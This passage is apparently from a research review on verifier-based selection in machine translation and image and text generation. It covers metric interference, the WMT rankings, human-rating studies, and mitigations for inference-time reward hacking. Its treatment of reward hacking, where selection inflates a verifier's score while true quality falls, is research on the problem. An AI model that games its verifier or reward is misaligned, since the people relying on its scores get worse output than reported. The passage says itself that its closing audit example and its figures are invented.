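| A: "The meeting was moved to Friday." | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| B: "The meeting was postponed to Friday." | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| C: "They postponed the session." | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

B wins because it shares most of its wording with A and the word "postponed" with C. If the source sentence meant that the meeting would take place earlier than planned, B would be wrong and A right, but B would still win. MBR decoding favors the candidate that agrees most with the others, so it also favors mistakes that most candidates share.

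The table has $N^2$ entries, so choosing among 100 candidates for one sentence takes 10,000 calls to a neural network. Trabelsi and colleagues avoid most of these calls by computing a sixteenth of the entries and estimating the rest, with no loss in quality as measured by COMET.

When researchers use COMET both to choose translations by MBR decoding and to evaluate them, the verifier is nearly a metric oracle. The only difference is that the final evaluation uses human references.

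### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use "metric interference" to mean tuning a system and evaluating it with the same or related metrics. They used Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialized in translation, to generate 20 candidates for each sentence in a 2023 test set, then selected among them by MBR decoding with different metrics. The baseline was greedy decoding, which builds a single translation by always taking the most probable next token. The table shows some English-to-Chinese results. MetricX, another learned metric, estimates errors, so lower is better.

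| Selected by | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

Selecting translations by COMET raised their COMET score by 1.16 points. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a difference of that size would normally mean people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. They think this figure is too high when COMET has also chosen the translations, because chrF fell by 3.48 points and BLEURT by 0.34.

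The drop in BLEURT is the weaker of these two warnings. BLEURT was practically unchanged with 50 candidates, and also with a generator ten times as large. In the other three language directions tested, selecting with COMET raised it. chrF dropped in all of these tests, but that may not mean the translations were worse. A good translation that uses different words from the reference gets a low chrF score, and Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that lexical metrics may be biased against output chosen by a learned metric.

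Agreement between two metrics on ordinary translations poorly predicts how selecting by one metric affects scores on the other. Across translations of the same source sentence, COMET's scores had a rank correlation of 0.67 with chrF and 0.56 with CometKiwi, but selecting by COMET sharply lowered chrF and raised CometKiwi.

The researchers compared two ways of improving on Tower-v2-7B's greedy translations. When they used the 70-billion-parameter version of the model without any selection, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. The two metrics agreed for about 63% of sentences when the researchers kept the smaller model and selected translations by COMET, but for about 33%, COMET scored the new translation higher and chrF scored the old one higher.

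Disagreement became only moderately more common, but almost all of it now favored COMET. Even for sentences where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost two points on average. Selecting by BLEURT distorted COMET's scores similarly but less strongly. This matters because researchers often select with one learned metric and evaluate with another, assuming the second is independent.

Language models that grade translations have the same problem. Pombal and colleagues tested two of them, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, on Chinese-to-English translation. InstructScore's values are negative, and higher is better for all four measures.

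| Selected by | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Selecting with either judge greatly raised that judge's score and slightly raised the other's, but lowered both COMET and chrF. This looks more like metric gaming than the COMET results do, because COMET, which is trained on people's ratings of translations, also fell here. Selecting with InstructScore raised the Prometheus 2 score by 0.12, nearly a quarter of the gain from selecting with Prometheus 2 itself. A researcher who used one judge to select and the other to evaluate would have reported a small improvement.

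Interference is weaker when a metric only chooses the training data. The researchers trained a small language model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 examples that different quality estimators had picked from a pool of 10 million. Models tended to score higher on the metrics that had picked their training data, and on related metrics, but filtering improved scores on most metrics. With data picked by CometKiwi, even the lexical scores improved in all four language directions.

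### Systems that rank higher by metric than by people

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks systems in a yearly competition, first by automatic metrics and later by the ratings of professional annotators. In 2024, one entry, Unbabel-Tower70B, chose its translations by MBR decoding with COMET. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that it came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, but not in the human ranking. They think this was probably because the automatic ranking also used COMET. According to Pombal and colleagues, the ranking actually combined MetricX with a version of CometKiwi, which is related to COMET but is not the same metric.

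The metrics exaggerated Tower's lead, but people still rated it highly. It won in 8 language pairs and was the best of the systems that teams had submitted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best system overall, won in 9. Systems can share a win if the ratings don't separate them.

Pombal and colleagues used the human scores from this competition to check whether the distortion also appears when COMET is compared with human ratings. For English to Chinese, they compared Tower, and separately GPT-4, the system people rated best, with four systems that had not used COMET. The relation between COMET's scores and human scores was distorted for Tower in the same way as the relation between COMET and chrF. Tower and GPT-4 differ in many ways besides how their translations were selected, so this comparison can't attribute the whole distortion to MBR decoding.

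The same data offer a test of whether another metric would have been a better judge. For every pair of systems that included Tower, the researchers compared how confident a metric and the human raters were about which of the two was better. A score of 1 means that they always agreed exactly. COMET scored 0.828, MetricX 0.822, xCOMET (a newer relative of COMET) 0.820 and chrF 0.596. Replacing COMET with another learned metric would therefore not have helped, although COMET had chosen Tower's translations. Relying on chrF, the metric least affected by the selection, would have been much worse. (Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction, MINTAdjust, which estimates a fairer COMET score from other metrics.)

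*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic results may favor systems that use quality estimation or MBR decoding, and that human evaluation will replace them. The ranking combined two language-model judges with MetricX and xCOMET rather than relying on a single metric.

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but people rated it well below the best systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro won in 14 of the pairs that people judged. Shy-hunyuan-MT was nevertheless the best of the systems that kept to the competition's limits on training data and models. The gap fits the organizers' warning, but a ranking of finished systems can't show whether selection, training or something else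 caused it.

### Translators' ratings of reranked output

Two studies isolate the effect of selection by having people rate output from the same generator with and without it. The earlier one is by Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*. Its baseline was beam search, a standard method that looks for the most probable translation. The researchers compared it with four ways of selecting:

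1. Reranking by COMET-QE alone.
2. Tuned reranking, which adds up the scores of four quality estimators and the generator's own log-probability, with weights chosen to maximize COMET on separate data.
3. MBR decoding with COMET.
4. Tuned reranking to narrow down the candidates, followed by MBR decoding among those that remain.

The experiments covered two large models trained on many millions of sentences and two small ones trained on about 200,000. Professional translators rated the output for 300 sentences per dataset, none longer than 30 words, on a scale from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (a perfect translation). The translators saw the competing translations side by side in random order. A dagger marks results that are significantly better than beam search.

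| Method | German, large model | Russian, large model | German, small model | French, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 4.51 | 4.07 | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| COMET-QE reranking | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned reranking | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90† | 4.05† |
| MBR with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79† | 4.05† |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72† | 3.83† | 4.09† |

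Reranking by COMET-QE is a clear case of metric gaming. It raised COMET and lowered the human rating on all four datasets, though the rating fell by only 0.01 for the small German model. For Russian, COMET rose from 0.536 to 0.621 while the rating fell from 3.62 to 3.25. BLEURT, which was not used in the selection, also rose on every dataset. The two lexical metrics fell on every dataset, as the translators' ratings did.

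The lexical metrics were less reliable for the other methods. Tuned reranking lowered BLEU for both large models, from 36.0 to 34.3 for German and from 23.9 to 22.4 for Russian, but the translators rated its output slightly higher than beam search's. A fall in BLEU therefore doesn't show that the translations got worse, though it is a good reason to collect human ratings.

Selection with the other three methods mostly helped, particularly for the small models. A weaker generator has more room to improve because its typical output is further from its best. Tuned reranking may have done better than COMET-QE alone because combining scores reduces the effect of errors specific to one score, as in the image ensembles.

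In a second study, annotators marked every error in the large models' translations as minor, major or critical. The combined score subtracts 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major error and 10 for each critical error.

| Method | German: major errors | German: score | Russian: major and critical errors | Russian: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 139 | 95.66 | 288 | 79.78 |
| COMET-QE reranking | 204 | 93.47 | 334 | 76.25 |
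| Tuned reranking | 109 | 96.20 | 186 | 85.97† |
| MBR with COMET | 161 | 94.38 | 222 | 83.65 |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR | 138 | 95.44 | 179 | 86.78† |

(Nobody marked a critical error in the German translations.)

The second study confirms that reranking by COMET-QE made translations worse. For Russian, it also shows a much larger benefit from good selection than the first study did, with up to 38% fewer serious errors. Tuned reranking and the combined method roughly halved the number of wrongly chosen words. For German, MBR decoding raised COMET from 0.580 to 0.636 but led to more major errors than beam search, even though their average ratings in the first study were almost the same (4.27 for MBR decoding and 4.28 for beam search).

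### One candidate compared with 1,024

The generators in that study are small by current standards, and it used at most 200 candidates. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used five Qwen2.5 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and up to 1,024 candidates. They made every selection with one quality estimator, CometKiwi, and limited interference by evaluating the results only with other metrics and human raters.

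On six language pairs with plentiful training data, scores on all the learned metrics kept rising up to 1,024 candidates. BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF, peaked at about 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly. To settle which trend was right, four bilingual annotators rated English–Japanese translations of 50 segments for each model size, with one candidate and with 1,024.

| Model | Mean rating, one candidate | Mean rating, best of 1,024 | Gain |
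|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.71 | 62.24 | 16.5 |
| 7B | 44.66 | 67.42 | 22.8 |
| 14B | 60.22 | 69.84 | 9.6 |
| 32B | 67.14 | 73.02 | 5.9 |
| 72B | 69.42 | 74.58 | 5.2 |

The human references averaged 73.49. The annotators evidently noticed the improvement, especially for the smaller models. They rated only the two extremes, however, so their ratings can't show whether quality declined after 32 candidates, as the lexical metrics suggest.

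The baseline also makes selection look more effective than it is. With one candidate, the output is a random sample from the model, which is often worse than a translation from beam search or greedy decoding. Fernandes and colleagues found that random samples were so poor that reranking them usually failed to match beam search. Some of the gain in the table therefore only makes up for the low quality of random samples.

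In the human ratings, the 3B model with selection from 1,024 candidates beat a single sample from the 14B model but not from the 32B model. The 7B model with selection was practically level with the 32B model and behind the 72B model. These ratings support a weaker claim than Tan and colleagues' conclusion that small models with 1,024 candidates consistently outperform larger models with one.

Learned metrics may rate selected translations more highly than people do. For English–Chinese, the 3B model with 1,024 candidates scored slightly higher on xCOMET than a single sample from the 72B model, 77.7 against 77.3. In the human ratings for English–Japanese, the same 3B setup was seven points behind. This is only a hint because the two results come from different language pairs, but metric interference would produce this pattern.

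### Chinese output for Icelandic readers

Selection failed badly for English to Icelandic, the only language pair in this study with little training data. For all models except the largest, BLEU and chrF++ dropped substantially as the number of candidates grew, while every learned metric kept rising.

Tan and colleagues report CometKiwi scores for translations of one sentence about prison oversight. A single sample, in garbled Icelandic, scored 0.30. The best of 256 candidates was partly in Chinese and scored 0.41. The best of 1,024 was almost entirely in Chinese and scored 0.80.

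The Chinese text is a fair translation of the English. CometKiwi's input includes only the source sentence and the translation, not the requested language, so it may have correctly scored the text as a good translation, though into the wrong language. The other learned metrics had an Icelandic reference for comparison and still failed to detect the wrong language. These networks are trained on many languages, so they probably respond more to meaning than to language.

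This resembles the theoretical case in which a verifier gives a large undeserved bonus to a few rare candidates. Human raters would have noticed the Chinese text, but the study collected ratings only for Japanese.

### How much human ratings can settle

The Gaussian example with a shared error shows the need for a measurement whose errors differ from those of the selection metric, and human ratings provide one. They showed that COMET-QE reranking made translations worse even though COMET and BLEURT scores both rose, and that several other kinds of selection improved translations even though BLEU fell. No combination of the automatic metrics in these studies could have established both findings.

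The smallest difference that human ratings can detect depends mainly on the number of sentences rated. With 300 sentences per dataset, Fernandes and colleagues found a gain of 0.10 points statistically significant, but not gains of 0.05 or less. Because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many sentences. This is affordable for short texts, since the translators earned $18 to $20 an hour and rated about 50 sentences an hour. At that rate, 300 sentences cost roughly $110 to $120, and 1,200 would have cost less than $500.

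Fifty segments are enough to detect only large effects. If the gain from selection varies between segments with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 50 segments has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, as large as the gains for the two biggest Qwen models. Tan and colleagues report no significance tests, but the gains for the three smaller models are large enough to be convincing, and all five models show a gain. However, the 7B model's single samples received a lower average rating than the 3B model's, which is probably noise and suggests how far off such averages can be.

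The rating method matters as well. Tuned reranking raised translators' overall ratings of the Russian translations by an insignificant 0.03 points, but it reduced serious errors by about a third in a separate rating where annotators marked each error. Overall ratings may be too coarse to show the improvement, or the translators and annotators may have had different standards.

Most of this evidence also covers a narrow range of text. The translators in the 2022 study saw only short sentences, and the 2025 ratings cover one language pair. The WMT evaluations cover news, fiction, speech and social media posts in many languages, but they compare different systems, so they can't isolate the effect of selection. In none of these studies did people rate long documents from one generator with and without selection.

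Small samples are least informative about rare failures. If selection produced text in the wrong language for one sentence in 100, a sample of 50 would contain no such sentence 61% of the time, and a sample of 300 would still contain none 5% of the time. People would find a failure like the Icelandic one much sooner by first reading the selected translations with the highest verifier scores than by reading a random sample.

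## Trials of ways to limit and detect metric gaming

Human ratings can expose metric gaming, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers have also tried to prevent it during selection or correct the scores afterwards. Local search, ensembles of verifiers and Fréchet distances in several feature spaces each helped somewhat in the experiments above. Other remedies change when sampling stops, which candidate is selected, or how researchers count scores and costs.

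### Stopping early

If the best wrong answer eventually overtakes the best right one, sampling should stop at about the crossover, $n^\star$. The formula for $n^\star$ needs the mean and spread of the scores of right and wrong answers, which a user doesn't know. Yano and colleagues estimate them from unlabeled scores. Their tail-tension rule treats each problem separately:

1. Draw at least 32 answers and score them.
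2. Fit a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores. Treat the one with the higher mean as the right answers and the other as the wrong ones.
3. If the wrong answers have the larger spread, calculate $n^\star$.
4. Stop if $n^\star$ is no larger than the number of answers already drawn. Otherwise draw more and repeat.

They tested the rule on the stored answers from *Large Language Monkeys*, with up to 8,192 samples per problem. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Hacking cases" are those Yano and colleagues classified as reward hacking.

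| Reward model | All cases, no stopping | All cases, early stopping | Hacking cases, 32 samples | Hacking cases, no stopping | Hacking cases, early stopping | Computing saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 37.3 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 28% |
| Skywork 4B | 37.5 | 37.6 | 25.2 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 21% |
| Skywork 8B | 39.5 | 39.4 | 15.7 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 | 32% |

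The rule reduces computation with almost no loss in overall accuracy, although it loses up to 0.4 points at intermediate budgets. It is only partly effective against gaming, recovering 29% to 44% of the accuracy lost between 32 and 8,192 samples in the hacking cases. A fixed limit of 32 samples would have avoided that loss but lowered accuracy over all cases by about 3 to 6 points.

The fit can also misclassify wrong answers as right. Yano and colleagues therefore suggest stopping only if the two means differ by at least 1.0. This threshold cuts the share of cases in which stopping could do harm from 1.39% to 0.40%, but it also cuts the share in which stopping could help from 71% to 57%.

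A more serious weakness is the assumption that the scores form two groups. A mixture of two Gaussians will also fit a single lopsided group. If the scores have a long tail on the low side, as they often did for these reward models, the fit tends to give a narrow group with a high mean and a wide one with a low mean, the pattern that triggers stopping. With means one unit apart and spreads of 0.7 and 1.3, $n^\star$ is 4, so the rule stops at its minimum of 32. Stopping there does no harm if every answer is right, but images usually differ in quality by degrees, so the rule could end a search that was still finding better ones. Yano and colleagues leave scores without two clear groups to future work.

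### Softer rules for choosing the winner

Early stopping still gives the win to the highest score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study a softened rule that picks candidate $i$ with probability

$$\Pr(i)=\frac{e^{\lambda V(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda V(x_j)}}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0, the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N selection. Suppose the verifier scores huskies 1 if they face the camera and 0 otherwise. With many candidates and $\lambda=1$, 58% of the chosen huskies face the camera, compared with a third without selection and 96% with best-of-8 selection.

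Another proposed method, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of candidates at random from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and keeps the top-scoring candidate. It gives almost the highest verifier score possible for a given divergence from the generator, but the user still has to choose the average number of candidates.

HedgeTune, their method for setting these parameters, needs a sample of outputs with both a verifier score and a trustworthy one. It converts the verifier's scores to percentiles $u$ and estimates the true quality $r(u)$ at each percentile. The winner of $n$ candidates has a percentile with density $nu^{n-1}$, so its expected quality is the average of $r(u)$ under that density. Setting the derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives

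$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

Khalaf and colleagues prove that expected quality turns at most once as $n$ grows, so an ordinary root search can find the peak.

For example, suppose quality equals the percentile, except that the top 5% of outputs are worthless. Expected quality is then $\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}$, which is 0.45 for one candidate, peaks at 0.62 for four, and drops to 0.07 for 50. The softened rule with the best $\lambda$ raises the result for 50 candidates to about 0.59, but drawing only four candidates without softening does slightly better with less than a tenth as many samples.

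The same caution applies to their first experiment. They took 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relation between verifier score and quality in the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, the softened rule achieved 10% more true reward than best-of-N selection with the same number of samples. In the second experiment, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one and used the larger one as the standard. Where quality first rose and then fell, the tuned softened rule reached the peak and stayed there. Where a small model's scores conflicted with the standard throughout, the best setting was $\lambda=0$, which means no selection.

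HedgeTune's main limitation is that it needs those trustworthy scores at least once. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language-model judge or a reward model that takes more compute to run, but then any error the judge shares with the verifier affects the tuning.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes a more cautious rule, InferenceTimePessimism, which penalizes the chi-squared divergence from the generator. Let $w(x)$ be how many times as often the rule returns output $x$ as the generator produces it. Maximizing the average score minus this penalty gives

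$$w(x)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{V(x)-c}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $c$ makes the weights average 1. The weight grows in a straight line with the score, while in the softened rule it grows exponentially. The rule applies it by rejection sampling, keeping candidates with probabilities that depend on their weights.

Scores have an upper limit, so $w$ does too, however many candidates the user draws. If the verifier badly overrates one output in a hundred, best-of-300 selection returns such an output about 95% of the time, but a rule whose weights never exceed 5 returns one at most 5% of the time.

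On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-N selection rose and then fell as N grew, while accuracy under the pessimistic rule did not fall. Someone still has to choose $\beta$, and no rule can make up for a poor verifier. The paper proves that for any rule there are cases in which the shortfall against a better generator is at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

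where $\varepsilon$ is the verifier's root mean squared error and $C$ is how many times as often the better generator produces its own outputs, on average, as the generator in use does. With $C=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is a quarter of a point on a scale whose maximum is at least 1.

### Scoring variety across a set

None of these rules compares the chosen images with one another. Ma and colleagues suggested using verifiers that score a whole set of images, but there is only indirect evidence so far that these preserve variety.

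A set-level verifier needs a measure of variety that is cheap to update. One candidate is the Vendi Score, which *Flash-BoN* calculates from DINOv2 features. It puts the similarity of every pair of images into a matrix, scales the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ to add up to 1, and returns

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

For ten images, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 10 if they are all completely different. If two huskies counted as identical when both or neither faced the camera, and as completely different otherwise, a set with a third of its huskies facing the camera would score 1.89 before best-of-8 selection and 1.18 after it.

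A verifier could choose each new image by its quality plus the variety it adds to the set. Once the set had enough huskies facing the camera, the verifier would choose one in profile even if its quality score were slightly lower. But malformed images also differ from the rest, so giving variety too much weight would favor them, much as isolated images inflate recall.

Flash-BoN found a correlation of 0.75, across methods and generators, between variety among the candidates before selection and the final benchmark score. A faster method makes more candidates in the same time, which raises both variety and the score, so the correlation is weak evidence that variety itself improves the result. The correlation also gives no information about variety among the selected candidates.

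### Correcting a metric that chose the samples

Pombal and colleagues leave the selection alone and correct the evaluation. In their main test of MINTAdjust, COMET had chosen the translations of one system, Tower, so its scores for that system were inflated. The method has two steps:

1. Take translations that Tower produced without selection, and train a random forest to predict their COMET scores from chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
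2. Calculate those four metrics for every system's translations, and use the forest's prediction in place of COMET.

The forest learns how COMET relates to the other metrics from outputs that COMET did not influence. If selection then raises COMET by five points while the other metrics hardly change, the forest's prediction hardly changes either. The method needs no human ratings.

Pombal and colleagues compared the corrected scores with human judgments from the 2024 translation competition, using the agreement measure on which 1 is perfect. Over all pairs of systems that included Tower, MINTAdjust scored 0.8278 and uncorrected COMET 0.8277. Over pairs that matched Tower with one of three strong rivals (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), MINTAdjust scored 0.685 and COMET 0.678, and no other single metric exceeded 0.652. With at most 32 of these pairs, the difference of 0.007 could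 easily be due to chance.

The choice of input metrics mattered more. With only metrics that use a human reference, agreement over all pairs rose to 0.851, and to 0.866 when the forest was trained on the other systems' translations instead of Tower's. However, a plain average of the same metrics, scaled sentence by sentence, reached 0.846. With lexical metrics alone, MINTAdjust's agreement was only 0.607. Pombal and colleagues also picked the best versions using the same competition data on which they report results, so these versions may do less well on other data.

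Pombal and colleagues call the input metrics "safe", but they mean only less biased, because selecting by COMET also distorts related metrics. In the Gaussian example with a shared error, quality rises by 1.45. The predicted gain is only 0.72 if the correction relies on a metric without the shared error, because regression shrinks noisy signals, and 1.93, a third too high, if the metric has the same error. A corrected score can therefore help to rank systems, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how much selection improved the output.

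### Counting the verifier's time

A method can also look better than it is when the reported figures leave out some of the computing it uses. In *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe two searches that score partly finished images. Breadth-first search refines many images in parallel and gives more continuations to those with higher scores. Depth-first search follows one image until its score drops below a threshold, then adds noise back and tries again. They report that both use computing more efficiently than best-of-N selection.

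Such searches call the verifier far more often than best-of-N selection does. If an image takes 3 seconds to generate and 0.5 seconds to score, best-of-N selection needs 3.5 seconds per candidate. A search that scores each image ten times during denoising needs 8 seconds. Both use the same number of denoising steps per image, but best-of-N selection can try more than twice as many candidates in the same time.

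Flash-BoN measures this effect with a seven-billion-parameter verifier, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With the generator Wan2.1 1.3B, breadth-first search was marginally the best method at large budgets when every method used the same number of denoising steps, but it did worse than best-of-N selection when they had equal time. The table below shows the average benchmark score over a 300-second run per prompt on GenAI-Bench, a test of complex prompts.

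| Method | Wan2.1 1.3B | Wan2.1 14B | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Depth-first search | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Zero-order search | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Best-of-N | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Flash-BoN | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Best-of-N selection also beat the three searches on the other two benchmarks with all three generators. Flash-BoN extends best-of-N selection by making many rough drafts, skipping some of the network's layers and extrapolating others. It then picks one draft and finishes only that one at full quality.

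The size of the reversal depends on the verifier. ImageReward takes about 25 milliseconds per image, so a search that used it would lose much less time. The conversion that lets FLUX.1-dev branch during generation also lowers image quality somewhat, which puts the guided searches at a further disadvantage with that generator. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that, in language models too, adding a reward model to best-of-N selection further increased the waiting time.

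A slower verifier can still be worth using if it is more accurate. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored each draft with a whole number from 1 to 10, two or more drafts tied for the top score on over 80% of prompts, and at least 20 tied on about 30% of prompts. The choice among the tied drafts was effectively random. Comparing the leading drafts in pairs took longer but improved the result within the same time limit. A verifier with 72 billion parameters was more accurate, but it was so slow that the harm from having fewer drafts to choose from outweighed the gain in accuracy.

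Processor time is only one way to measure the resources a sample uses. Iyengar tested SPLIT, which uses a small labeled set to plan sampling, with five such measures, and it stayed within 0.62 percentage points of the best plan under all of them. SPLIT only has to rank the options correctly, so an error that affects every option equally does not change its choice.

### Auditing a best-of-64 result

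Suppose a team reports that choosing the best of 64 images raised a small generator's score on a benchmark for object colors from 0.60 to 0.75. A larger generator scored 0.72 with one image per prompt, so the team concludes that selection makes the small generator better than the larger one. The verifier that selects the images is a preference model based on BLIP, and the benchmark uses another version of BLIP to answer questions about each image. This example is invented, including the measurements below.

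An auditor would begin by listing what the verifier and the benchmark share. Here they share a network and the captioned images it learned from, but only the verifier also learned from human ratings. Shared components can affect the measured improvement. The Fréchet distance of the reweighted faces, for example, fell far more in the features of another ImageNet classifier than in CLIP's. In Flash-BoN, the ImageReward score rose from 0.33 to about 1.22 when ImageReward selected the images, but only to about 0.65 when another preference model, HPSv3, selected them.

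Next, the auditor plots the verifier's score and the benchmark score against N, using random subsets of the 64 candidates for smaller values of N so that no new images are needed. A third measure should come from an unrelated model family. To check colors, an object detector can locate each object and a short program can read the color from its pixels.

| N | Verifier score, in standard deviations | BLIP benchmark | Detector and pixel colors | Vendi Score of ten winners |
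|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 3.4 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 2.6 |

The detector confirms an improvement up to 16 candidates. After that, only the two BLIP scores rise, much as CLIPScore kept rising in the beam search experiment after ImageReward had begun to fall. Even if all three curves had risen together, the gain might still not be real. With a Gaussian shared error, the share of the benchmark's gain that reflects no real improvement is the same at every N, so the shape of the curves can't reveal it. The auditor would have to compare the sizes of the gains and collect human judgments.

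The last column requires new images because, as in the DrawBench experiment, variety can't be measured from one winner per prompt. For each of 50 prompts, the auditor generates ten separate batches of 64 candidates and compares the ten winners. This takes about 31 hours on one processor, at 3.5 seconds per candidate. The winners' Vendi Score falls by half, which the benchmark can't detect. Classifier selection on ImageNet similarly lowered recall while raising Inception Score.

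For the human comparison, raters see pairs of images for 300 prompts in random order, without knowing how either image was chosen. They judge agreement with the prompt separately from appearance. On agreement, they prefer the best of 16 to an unselected image in 64% of pairs, but prefer the best of 64 to the best of 16 in only 49%, with a margin of error of about six points. The comparison includes N = 16 because the translation study rated only N = 1 and N = 1,024, so it could not show where quality stopped improving. Human ratings are necessary because COMET and BLEURT both rose when reranking by COMET-QE made translations worse. The auditor also looks through the images with the highest verifier scores, where a failure like the Chinese output for Icelandic readers would appear first.

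The comparison with the larger generator should use equal time. The small generator takes 224 seconds to make and score 64 images. If the larger one needs 12 seconds per image, it can make and score 17 in that time. The best of those 17 scores 0.70 on the detector's measure, compared with 0.65 for the small generator's best of 64. Flash-BoN found a similar gap between real generators. With its drafts, Wan2.1 1.3B needed 300 seconds to match the result that the 14-billion-parameter version reached in 120 to 150 seconds. The team can still claim that selection improves its small generator's colors, but 16 candidates and 56 seconds per prompt are enough for that.
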